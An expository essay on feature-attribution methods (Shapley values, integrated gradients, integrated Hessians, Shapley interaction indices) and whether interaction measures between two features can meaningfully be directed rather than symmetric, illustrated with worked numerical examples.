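# Directed and symmetric feature interactions: why one feature can influence another's attribution more than the reverse

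## Attribution scores, baselines and interactions

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model turns a list of features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan form, into a number, and an attribution method scores each feature for its part in that number. But features often work jointly. A model of crop yield may predict a low yield from water or fertiliser alone and a high yield from both, and a list with one score per feature can't show this joint effect. Interaction measures try to capture it by scoring pairs of features. Most are symmetric, which means they give each pair one number regardless of the order of its features. A directed measure gives each pair two numbers, so the amount that water changes fertiliser's score can differ from the amount that fertiliser changes water's score.

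A directed measure of this kind is a statement about attribution scores, so it can only be as clear as the scores are.

### Removing a feature

For an input x = (x1, …, xd) with d features, a model makes a prediction f(x). An attribution is a list of d numbers, positive for a feature that pushed the prediction up and negative for one that pushed it down. Both directions are relative to some reference point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. A feature's score needs the same comparison, but most models cannot run with an input missing. An image classifier, for example, requires a value for every pixel.

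The usual solution is to use a baseline, a reference input b whose values replace those of the features one wants to remove. To remove feature 2, one sets x2 to b2 and leaves everything else unchanged, which gives a masked input. The notation f(S) means the model's prediction when the features in the set S keep their actual values and all the others take their baseline values. So f(∅) is the baseline prediction and f(N), where N is the set of all features, is the prediction to be explained.

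Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for image models and a vector of zeros for text models. They advised choosing a baseline where the prediction is close to zero and the input carries no signal, but such a baseline is hard to find. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zeros baseline can give odd scores when the meaning of zero is arbitrary, as when a category is coded as 0 or 1. A baseline of population averages avoids the coding problem, but a person of exactly average height and weight then gets a score of zero for both, however heavily the model relies on them.

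The choice of baseline can change which features get credit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the model x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients (explained below) attributes 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2, because only feature 2 differs from the baseline. Both attributions are correct, but they explain changes from different starting points.

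One can also average over values from a dataset instead of using a fixed baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of setting up the Shapley value for a model give very different results. A single fixed baseline is the simplest case, and it lets one compare methods while keeping the meaning of "removed" the same.

Most attribution methods aim for a property that game theorists call efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction,

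$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - f(b),$$

where φi is the score of feature i. The machine-learning literature also calls it completeness or summation to delta, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note. Efficiency gives the scores a unit. If a prediction stands 15 points above the baseline and a feature scores 7, then the method has put down 7 of those 15 points to that feature. Without efficiency a 7 is harder to read.

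### Three formulas

**The Shapley value.** Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the joint winnings of a group of players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP framework for explaining predictions on it. With features as the players, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

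The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to the features already in S. If we start at the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the prediction when that feature is switched, taken over all orders. Efficiency follows because the changes in any one order take the prediction from f(b) to f(x). They therefore add up to f(x) − f(b) in every order, and so do their averages.

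With two features there are only two orders, few enough to work through by hand. With d features there are 2^d masked inputs to run. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, and above that people estimate the scores by sampling.

**Gradient × input.** This one takes a single line:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The partial derivative for feature i is the rate at which the prediction changes when that feature alone changes slightly. It is multiplied by the input because an attribution is meant to measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums in two investments. If x1 is $100,000 and x2 is $1,000, the partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar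 would earn more in the second investment. The products are $105,000 and $10,000, which are the amounts the two investments contribute to the predicted $115,000.

Gradient × input works well for a linear model like this one. It can be badly wrong for a nonlinear model because it uses the slope at only one point. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the feature scores zero, even though it is the only feature and the prediction has risen from 0 to 1.

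**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this method as a repair. It takes the slope at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

When α is 0, the model receives the baseline, and when α is 1, it receives the input. In between, every feature has moved the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its input value. The integral is the average slope in feature i along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in that feature. On the function with the plateau, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is therefore ½, which gives the correct score of 2 × ½ = 1.

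The method is efficient in the technical sense that the attributions sum to the change in the prediction from f(b) to f(x). Over each tiny step along the line, each feature contributes its slope times its movement, and adding these contributions over all features and steps gives the whole change. The method also takes fairly little compute. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points on the line are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the right total.

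Integrated gradients is one of the path methods, which sum gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. The related Shapley value averages over all the routes that move one feature the whole way before changing the next. The choice of route can change the scores substantially. For the function min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients follows a straight line along which x1 is always the smaller value, so feature 1 gets the full score of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, since the prediction stays at 0 until both features have moved from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, called a preference between these two results "somewhat subjective".

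### The pure interaction

A small example makes it possible to see exactly what the methods disagree about. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2,$$

a function that Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, use to compare interaction measures. Let the input be (3, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). There are four masked inputs, counting the baseline and the full input:

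- neither feature present: f(0, 0) = 0
- only feature 1 present: f(3, 0) = 3
- only feature 2 present: f(0, 2) = 0
- both present: f(3, 2) = 3 + 3·4 = 15

One simple way to score features is to remove each one and measure how much the prediction drops. Removing feature 1 lowers it from 15 to 0, a loss of 15, and removing feature 2 lowers it from 15 to 3, a loss of 12. These losses add up to 27, but removing both features loses only 15. The sum counts 12 points twice because removing either feature loses them.

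No two scores can match the effect of every removal, because they would have to be 15 and 12 and also add up to 15. Ancona and colleagues proved a general result of this sort for a group of methods that includes gradient × input and integrated gradients. The scores from these methods match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. Otherwise, one score per feature is not enough to capture the effects of removing all the different groups.

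The 12 points have a name. The pure interaction of two features is the prediction with both, minus the predictions with each alone, plus the baseline prediction:

$$I = f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, b_2) - f(b_1, x_2) + f(b_1, b_2).$$

Here that is 15 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 12. We add the baseline prediction back because both subtracted terms include it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call this quantity a synergy. It is zero whenever either feature is at its baseline value, as it should be for an effect that requires both features to be present.

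The prediction is now the sum of four parts. It is 0 at the baseline, feature 1 adds 3 by itself, feature 2 adds nothing by itself because it only appears multiplied by x1, and the pair adds 12. In this example, the pure interaction I equals the term x1·x2², but it can't always be read directly off the formula because, like the other quantities here, it depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), the four predictions would be 2, 6, 5 and 15, and the pure interaction would be 15 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 6.

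### Three sets of scores

For the Shapley value, consider the two orders of arrival. If feature 1 comes first it lifts the prediction from 0 to 3, and feature 2 then lifts it from 3 to 15. If feature 2 comes first it does nothing, and feature 1 then lifts the prediction from 0 to 15. The averages are

- feature 1: (3 + 15)/2 = 9
- feature 2: (12 + 0)/2 = 6

The other two methods both use the slopes, which are 1 + x2² in feature 1 and 2·x1·x2 in feature 2. At the input, the slopes are 5 and 12, so gradient × input gives 3·5 = 15 and 2·12 = 24. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the line (3α, 2α) as α goes from 0 to 1, where they are 1 + 4α² and 12α². The average of α² over this range is 1/3, so the average slopes are 7/3 and 4, and the scores are 3·7/3 = 7 and 2·4 = 8.

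| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Feature 1's score, taken apart | Feature 2's score, taken apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 9 | 6 | 15 | 3 + I/2 | I/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3 + I/3 | 2I/3 |
| Gradient × input | 15 | 24 | 39 | 3 + I | 2I |

The Shapley value and integrated gradients both produce attributions that sum to 15, but for the same model, input and baseline, the Shapley value ranks feature 1 higher while integrated gradients ranks feature 2 higher. Both methods give feature 1 the 3 points it contributes by itself. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 12 points between the two features.

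The Shapley value always splits a pure interaction equally. It depends only on the four predictions listed earlier, which are not enough to determine that x2 is squared. Integrated gradients is affected by the square because it uses the gradient along the line from zero to the input. Both features grow by the same percentage at each step along this line, but a 1% rise in x1 raises x1·x2² by 1%, while a 1% rise in x2 raises it by about 2%. Feature 2 therefore receives twice as much attribution as feature 1 at every step, for a total of 8 of the 12 points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients divides any product of powers measured from the baseline in proportion to the exponents.

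Gradient × input also splits the interaction in a ratio of one to two, but it multiplies I by each feature's exponent. It therefore credits 12 points to feature 1 and 24 to feature 2, three times the 12 points the interaction contributes. Adding the 3 points from feature 1 alone gives a total of 39 instead of 15, so gradient × input is not efficient here.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn lean towards integrated gradients as the fairer way to divide credit, and they use an extreme example to argue for it. In x1^100·x2, with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x1 a 100/101 share of the credit, while the Shapley value splits it equally, which they find intuitively wrong. The example does not settle much, because setting either feature to zero makes the whole product zero. If credit measures what the prediction would lose without a feature, equal shares look reasonable.

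The interaction I exists only when both features are present. Each of the three methods includes some of I in both features' scores, so each feature's score depends on whether the other is present. We can measure this dependence by setting feature 2 to its baseline value, recomputing feature 1's score and seeing how far it falls. Repeating the test with the features swapped shows whether feature 2's score falls by the same amount.

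## Interaction measures that give one number per pair

Most interaction measures return a single number for each pair of features, so they don't test the two directions separately. These measures fall into two families, which are symmetric for different reasons. Set-based measures score a group of features directly from the model's predictions on masked inputs. Serial methods apply an attribution method to the model and then apply it again to the resulting scores. Critics object to serial methods on grounds that don't apply to set-based measures.

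### Second differences

With two features, the pure interaction I compares four predictions. With more features, the same comparison is possible while some of the others are present, and the result can depend on which ones. For features i and j and a set S of other features, the second difference is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S).$$

When S is empty, this is I. We can group the four terms as the amount that i adds to the prediction when j is present minus the amount it adds when j is absent, or as the same comparison with i and j swapped. Both groupings use the same four predictions with the same signs, so they are equal. In the running example, feature 1 adds 15 points when feature 2 is present and 3 when it is absent, a difference of 12. Feature 2 adds 12 points when feature 1 is present and 0 when it is absent, also a difference of 12.

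Symmetric measures are easy to describe in directed language. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) say that an average of second differences measures how the presence of j changes i's contribution. A feature's "contribution" here is the change in the prediction when we add the feature, not its attribution score. In their example, a value of 0.1 means that masking j reduces i's contribution by 0.1. This statement stays true if we swap i and j.

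### Möbius terms and the two Shapley indices

The Möbius transform extends the pure interaction to groups of any size. For a group S it is

$$m_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T).$$

For a pair, this is I again. For three features, it is what remains of the prediction after we subtract the baseline, the three individual effects and the three pairwise effects. The formula depends only on which features are in the group, so their order doesn't matter. All the terms, including the baseline prediction, add up to f(x).

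Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that this is the only way to score every group that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the change in the prediction. A group must get zero if it contains a feature that the model doesn't use. A group must also get zero if changing its members, with every other feature at its baseline, never changes the prediction. If a group's score is zero for some function, adding that function to the model must leave the group's score unchanged.

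The trouble is the number of groups. Twenty features have more than a million, so most measures stop at pairs and have to do something with the larger interactions. Take the model

$$g(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3$$

at the input (2, 3, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The prediction is 6 with features 1 and 2 present, 12 with all three, and 0 for every other masked input. The Möbius terms are therefore 6 for the pair {1, 2}, 6 for the group of three and 0 for everything else. A measure that only scores pairs must decide where to put the 6 points that belong to all three features.

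Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999. It averages the second difference over sets of other features, giving each set size equal weight. For features 1 and 2 in this example, the second difference is 6 without feature 3 and 12 with it, so the index is 9. For each of the other two pairs, the second difference is 0 without the remaining feature and 6 with it, so the index is 3. The three pairs add up to 15, although the prediction rose by only 12. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, note that this index gives up efficiency to satisfy a rule that defines the interactions of larger groups from those of smaller ones. They call the choice between the two properties subjective.

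The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Agarwal and Sundararajan published in 2020, keeps efficiency. Suppose the features arrive in random order, and let S be the set of features that arrive before both i and j. The index is the second difference at S, averaged over all orders. In the example, feature 3 arrives before both features 1 and 2 in a third of the orders, so their index is (2/3)·6 + (1/3)·12 = 8. Each of the other pairs gets (1/3)·6 = 2.

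| Group | Möbius transform | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All three | 6 | not scored | not scored |
| Sum | 12 | 15 | 12 |

The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair its own Möbius term plus a third of the three-way term. Features 1 and 3, for example, get a score of 2 even though they interact only when feature 2 is present. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn observe that the index emphasises groups of the largest size it scores, which may help or hurt depending on the purpose.

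In the running example, all three measures give the pair 12 because there are no other features to average over.

### Applying an attribution method to its own scores

An attribution score depends on the input, just as a prediction does, so serial methods attribute the score itself to the features. If feature 1 has a score of 9 at one input and 3 at another, they apply the same attribution method again to find which features account for the difference. Let ψij be the part of feature i's score that the second round attributes to feature j. With d features, this gives a d × d table. If the method is efficient, row i adds up to feature i's original score.

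In the running example, feature 1's Shapley value is 9 at the full input, 3 when only feature 1 is present, and 0 when feature 1 is at its baseline. If the second round adds feature 1 first, feature 1 raises this score from 0 to 3, and feature 2 then raises it from 3 to 9. If it adds feature 2 first, the score stays at 0 until feature 1 raises it to 9. Averaged over the two orders, feature 1 contributes 6 and feature 2 contributes 3. Feature 2's own score is 6 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the second round splits it into 3 and 3. The entry for the pair is therefore 3 in both rows.

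The two entries for a pair always match. The Shapley value divides each Möbius term equally among the n features in its group, so each gets 1/n of the term. Applying the Shapley value again divides that share by n, so the result is 1/n² of the term whichever feature we take first.

Game theorists had this construction long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Hausken and Mohr (2001), in *The value of a player in n-person games*, split the Shapley value into a matrix that gives the value of every player to every other player. They calculated each player's Shapley value inside every possible coalition, then how much the other players contributed to it, and illustrated the method with voting in the European Council of Ministers from 1981 to 1995. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this matrix is the serial Shapley value. Their proof mainly uses the fact that masked features add nothing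 to the prediction, so they drop out of the calculation, and a random order of all the features puts the remaining ones in a random order too.

In Hausken and Mohr's matrix, each player's row and column both sum to that player's Shapley value. In the running example, the rows (6, 3) and (3, 3) sum to 9 and 6, and so do the columns. Features 1 and 2 have the same value to each other, 3, although the phrase "value of every player to every other player" suggests a direction.

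### Why integrated Hessians is symmetric

Integrated gradients gives feature 2 twice as much of the interaction as feature 1, so one might expect a serial method based on gradients to behave differently. Janizek and colleagues proposed such a method, integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients to integrated gradients scores. It is named after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives.

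To derive its formula, we need the slope of feature i's score in feature j. That score is an average of slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. If we raise xj slightly, the point a fraction α of the way along the line moves by α times as much, which brings in a factor of α and a second derivative. The second round averages the result along another line, with β as the fraction. At that point, the factor xi − bi in feature i's score has shrunk to β times its full size. Putting this together, for two different features,

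$$\psi_{ij} = (x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(b+\alpha\beta(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

The only part of this formula that could depend on the order of i and j is the mixed partial derivative, the rate at which the slope in one feature changes as the other feature changes. But a mixed partial derivative is a second difference on a tiny scale. We move feature i by a small amount h and feature j by a small amount k, combine the four predictions as before, divide by hk and let h and k shrink toward zero. The two orders of differentiation agree whenever the second derivatives are continuous. Janizek and colleagues point out that this holds for networks with smooth activation functions, the nonlinear functions that a network's units apply to their inputs.

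We can check this on x1 + x1·x2². Its slope in feature 1 is 1 + x2², which changes with x2 at a rate of 2x2. Its slope in feature 2 is 2x1x2, which changes with x1 at the same rate. Adding up this rate over the whole rectangle between the baseline and the input gives 3 × 4 = 12, the pure interaction. Integrated Hessians instead takes a weighted average along the rectangle's diagonal, so it generally gives a different number.

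Another proof doesn't need second derivatives. Integrated gradients divides a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents, so feature i, with exponent pi, gets pi/P of the product, where P is the sum of the exponents. That score is the same product times a constant, so applying integrated gradients again for feature j multiplies it by pj/P. The result is pi·pj/P² times the product, whichever feature comes first. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend this rule to any function that equals a convergent sum of such products.

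In the running example, the interaction x1·x2² has exponents 1 and 2, so the fractions are 1/3 and 2/3. Each pair entry is (1/3)(2/3) = 2/9 of I. The individual entries are the squares of the fractions, 1/9 and 4/9 of I.

| Method | Feature 1's individual entry | Feature 2's individual entry | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius transform and both Shapley indices (as sets) | 3 | 0 | I = 12, one number |
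| Serial Shapley value | 3 + I/4 = 6 | I/4 = 3 | I/4 = 3 in each row |
| Integrated Hessians | 3 + I/9 = 4⅓ | 4I/9 = 5⅓ | 2I/9 = 2⅔ in each row |

In this table, the individual entry for a set-based measure is the feature's Möbius term. Some authors add the two pair entries of a serial method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do this, so their integrated Hessians score for this pair is 4I/9, or 5⅓.

The unequal treatment of the two features now appears in the individual entries, where feature 2 gets four times as much of the interaction as feature 1.

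### Leakage

Feature 2 adds nothing by itself in this example, but integrated Hessians gives it an individual entry of 5⅓, and the serial Shapley value gives it 3. Researchers call it leakage when part of a pure interaction ends up in the individual entries. Integrated Hessians leaks 5/9 of the interaction in total, and the serial Shapley value leaks half.

Leakage happens because the second round varies every feature, including the one whose score it is explaining. Feature 2's score drops to zero when feature 2 is set to its baseline, so the second round attributes part of that score to feature 2 itself, even though the score comes entirely from the interaction.

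Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat this as a failed test. An effect that requires two features belongs to the pair, and a method that scores pairs should assign none of it elsewhere. For example, Baniecki and colleagues trained a small transformer to add and subtract integers. A minus sign should have no effect without the number that follows it, but integrated Hessians gave the sign an individual effect.

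Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose a correction that assigns the Möbius terms for single features and pairs directly to those features and pairs, then applies integrated Hessians to the rest. In the running example, the pair then gets all 12 points. The correction doesn't change how larger interactions are split, so for a product of three features, each individual feature still gets a ninth of the total. Baniecki and colleagues' meta-attributions instead keep feature i at its actual value while the other features change.

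Janizek and colleagues give two interpretations of their score, and how serious the leakage objection is depends on which one we use. In one, ψij explains feature i's importance in terms of feature j. Leakage seems much less troubling under this interpretation, because a feature's score usually does depend on that feature's own value. They describe the individual entry as what remains of a feature's score after subtracting its interactions with all other features, so it equals the whole score if there are no such interactions. Under this description, the entry need not match the prediction with only that feature present.

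In the other interpretation, the score is what the two features together add to the prediction. I think the objection succeeds against this interpretation. The pair adds 12 points that neither feature can add alone, but integrated Hessians gives 2⅔, or 5⅓ if we add both entries.

Janizek and colleagues also timed their method, Integrated Hessians, on a five-layer network and estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would need about 1,000 hours to score all pairs of 500 features on 1,000 inputs. Integrated Hessians scales better because graphics processors can compute the second derivatives in parallel. In a test with simulated data, they removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error grew. They write that their method beat every competitor on all five types of interaction they tried, but in the caption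 of their plot, they exempt the sampled Shapley interaction index from that claim. Their evidence for the method's speed is therefore stronger than their evidence for its accuracy.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest that repeated attribution may suit someone who wants to emphasise interactions of every size up to some limit, while an index such as Shapley-Taylor may suit someone looking for strong interactions of one particular size.

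### Networks without second derivatives

Integrated Hessians has a more basic problem with networks that use ReLU, a very common activation function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Within each piece, the slope in one feature stays the same when another feature changes, so every mixed partial derivative is zero, and at the creases the derivatives don't exist.

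Integrated Hessians can miss an interaction in a ReLU function. For example, with a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, 1), ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) gives 0 with either feature alone and 1 with both, so the pure interaction is 1. A set-based measure detects it because it uses only predictions. The integrated Hessians formula averages second derivatives, which are zero on both sides of the kink at x1 + x2 = 1, so it returns 0.

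The formula fails here because its derivation moves a derivative inside an integral, which requires continuous derivatives. Applying the method twice still works if we differentiate the score directly. Past the crease, feature 1's integrated gradients score is x1·(1 − 1/(x1 + x2)), and its slope in x2 is x1/(x1 + x2)². Along the line to (1, 1), this slope is 0 for the first half and 1/(4β) for the second half. Its average is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, which is the pair entry in each row.

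For a large network, nobody can work out the scores by hand like this, so Janizek and colleagues smooth the network instead. They replace ReLU with a function called SoftPlus,

$$\text{SoftPlus}(z) = \frac{1}{s}\log\bigl(1+e^{sz}\bigr),$$

which rounds off the crease and comes closer to ReLU as the sharpness s increases. In the example above, the pair entry approaches the same 0.17 as s grows. The replacement happens after training, so the network doesn't need retraining, and they cite earlier work showing that it barely changes a network's predictions or attribution scores. There is a trade-off in choosing s, because a sharper curve stays closer to the original network but makes the integral harder to estimate. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of points needed for a given accuracy, and this bound grows with the square of s.

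Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, found that smoothing with SoftPlus produced noisy interactions in image classifiers, and chose another smooth approximation. They also warn about saturation, where the model's output is almost flat around the input. Second derivatives vanish there too, even in a smooth network, so the Hessian at the input can understate a strong interaction. They therefore use the Hessian only to find interacting pixels, and score the resulting groups with a different method. Saturation affects Integrated Hessians less because it averages along the whole line from the baseline to the input.

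### What the single number leaves out

One number per pair is enough to detect joint effects that attribution scores would hide. Janizek and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two features is on. With both on, the output is 0, the same as at the baseline with both off, and integrated gradients gives the same scores in both cases. The pure interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which shows that the two features cancel each other out.

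The sign of an interaction can also help explain why two models disagree. On the sentence "this movie was not bad", the language model DistilBERT predicted a positive review, and integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network predicted a negative review, and its interactions were mostly negative.

A single number per pair can't always show how much of each feature's score depends on the other feature. In the running example, the Shapley value gives each feature 6 points of the interaction, which is half of the set-based score of 12. One number is therefore enough for both features, and the leakage in the serial Shapley value was avoidable. Integrated gradients divides the same 12 points into 4 and 8, so no single share fits both features.

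A symmetric measure for integrated gradients therefore can't always preserve both the individual effects and the row sums. Integrated Hessians keeps the pair entries equal and the row sums correct, but it changes the individual effects from 3 and 0 to 4⅓ and 5⅓. Sum of Powers, a set-based measure that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derived from integrated gradients, keeps the individual effects at 3 and 0 and gives the pair a single value of 4 + 8 = 12. That value alone doesn't show whether the two features' shares are 4 and 8 or 6 and 6.

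## Why one might want two numbers per pair

Reporting each feature's share of an interaction is worthwhile only if the two shares answer a question that their total leaves open. The argument that they do rests on four claims:

- An explanation gives each feature a score of its own.
- That score can depend on which other features are present.
- How much i's score depends on j is a different question from how far i and j depart from adding up.
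- The answer can change when i and j trade places.

### Testing the claims

One can doubt whether attribution methods should give each feature its own score. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, write that when two features together predict more than the sum of what each predicts alone, the interaction "cannot be attributed cleanly to any of the involved variables", because it comes from using them together. Anyone who agrees can stop at the Möbius terms, which are 3 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and 12 for the pair. The presence of feature 2 doesn't change the 3, so the question of direction doesn't arise. It arises only when a method divides joint effects among single features, as Shapley values and integrated gradients do.

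For those people, scores must depend on other features wherever there is an interaction. Suppose a method is efficient and gives zero to any feature at its baseline. Feature 1's score must be 3 when only feature 1 is present, and feature 2's score must be 0 when only feature 2 is present. When both are present, the scores must add up to 15. That is a total gain of 12, so at least one score must depend on the other feature. In any model with two features, these gains add up to I, but efficiency doesn't determine how much of I each score gets.

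Depending on what the score measures, "how much does i's score depend on j?" can be a different question from "how strongly do i and j interact?" If a feature's score is the drop in the prediction when we remove it, each feature's presence changes the other's score by exactly I, so the two questions have the same answer. With Shapley values in the running example, each score changes by half of I. With integrated gradients, the scores rise by 4 and 8, which we can't work out from I alone.

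### The same change from different starting points

A serious objection to the claim that one feature can influence another's attribution more than the reverse is that departure from additivity is symmetric by definition. Suppose a model outputs 0 with neither feature, 1 with feature 1 alone, 4 with feature 2 alone and 10 with both. The pure interaction is 10 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 5 in both directions.

| | Other feature absent | Other feature present | Rise | Ratio |
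|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of feature 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Effect of feature 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 |

Each feature raises the other's effect by 5. But feature 2 makes feature 1's effect six times as large, while feature 1 makes feature 2's effect only 2.25 times as large. One might conclude from these ratios that feature 2 influences feature 1 more than the reverse.

The ratios don't contain new information about the interaction, though. Each ratio equals 1 + I/e, where e is the feature's effect on its own, so the two ratios here are 1 + 5/1 and 1 + 5/4. When all these quantities are positive, the feature with the smaller individual effect always gets the larger ratio. The ratio is also undefined when a feature has no effect alone, as with feature 2 in the running example.

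The same thing happens with real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses figures on lung cancer, smoking and asbestos. Without asbestos exposure, the risk per 1,000 people was 1.1 for non-smokers and 9.5 for smokers. With exposure, it was 6.7 for non-smokers and 45 for smokers. Smoking therefore added 8.4 cases per 1,000 without asbestos and 38.3 with it, while asbestos added 5.6 among non-smokers and 35.5 among smokers. Both effects grew by 29.9 cases, but the effect of smoking became 4.6 times as large and the effect of asbestos 6.3 times as large.

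Measuring the outcome on another scale does not give the interaction a direction. VanderWeele and Knol also compare the risks by division instead of subtraction. Smoking multiplied the risk by 8.6 without asbestos and by 6.7 with it, while asbestos multiplied it by 6.1 among non-smokers and by 4.7 among smokers. In both cases the second figure is 0.78 times the first, so the interaction is still symmetric, though it is now negative instead of positive. Whatever function we apply to the four predictions, their second difference is the same for either order of the features. We find a direction only when we compare each change with the feature's own effect.

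The other possible source of direction is the scoring rule. Consider two models with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1):

$$x_1 + 4x_2 + 5x_1x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1 + 4x_2 + 5x_1x_2^2.$$

Both models output 0, 1, 4 and 10 on the four masked inputs. Integrated gradients splits the 5-point interaction evenly in the first model, but in the second it gives 1⅔ points to feature 1 and 3⅓ to feature 2. As in the running example, the square changes the integrated gradients attributions but not the four predictions.

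### Negation, redundancy and single scores

People who want directed measures often cite examples from language, where one word seems to act on another. Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, discuss a negative film review containing the words "not" and "funny". By itself, "funny" counts against a negative prediction, but with "not" present it counts weakly in favour of one. They argue that "funny" could influence "not" more than "not" influences "funny", because "funny" further modifies "not".

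In their other main example, "you might not buy the ideas", they argue that "not" influences "buy" more than the reverse because "not" modifies "buy". So the negation exerts the stronger influence in this phrase but receives it in the other, although it negates its partner in both. If intuition about modifiers can support either direction, it is a poor way to check whether a directed measure is correct.

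Suppose a model scores a text's negativity as 0 when it contains neither "not" nor "funny", 2 with only "not", −3 with only "funny", and 3 with both. Adding "not" changes the effect of "funny" from −3 to 1, and adding "funny" changes the effect of "not" from 2 to 6. Both effects rise by 4, but only the effect of "funny" changes sign, which fits the intuition that "not" acts on "funny".

Geneticists make a similar distinction. *Ensemble epistasis*, a paper on how mutations combine, uses "sign epistasis" for cases where a mutation has a positive effect in one genetic background and a negative effect in another, and "reciprocal sign epistasis" for cases where this is true of both mutations. One-sided changes of sign are more robust than ratios because they depend only on the order of the predictions, so no increasing transformation of the outcome can remove them. However, they still come from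 adding the same amount to two different starting points.

Redundancy can be one-sided too. *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes mutual redundancy, where two features are interchangeable, from directional redundancy, where only one feature removes the other's influence. In one of the paper's film review examples, the word "worst" makes "surprisingly" redundant, but not vice versa.

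Suppose a model outputs 0 with neither feature, 3 with feature 1 alone, 10 with feature 2 alone and 10 with both. Feature 1's effect falls from 3 to 0 when feature 2 is present, and feature 2's effect falls from 10 to 7 when feature 1 is present. Both effects change by −3, so the interaction is symmetric. However, someone who wants a shorter explanation could drop feature 1 but not feature 2. I think this is a good reason to report two numbers, but the useful ones are the remaining effects, 0 and 7, rather than the changes.

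The most practical argument for two numbers per pair is that they can leave people with less to read. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, but someone who only wants to know why one feature scored so highly needs just the 99 influences on that feature and the part of its score due to the feature alone. Baniecki and colleagues call a measure hierarchically efficient when these parts add up to the feature's score, and they argue that symmetric measures obscure this structure.

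But a symmetric measure can also account for the features' scores if those scores are Shapley values. Baniecki and colleagues themselves prove that one can split up Shapley values by giving each feature half of each of its pair scores. For the earlier model x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 2. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 8 to the pair of features 1 and 2, and 2 to each of the other pairs. Feature 1 gets half of 8 plus half of 2, which is 5, and feature 3 gets half of 2 plus half of 2, which is 2.

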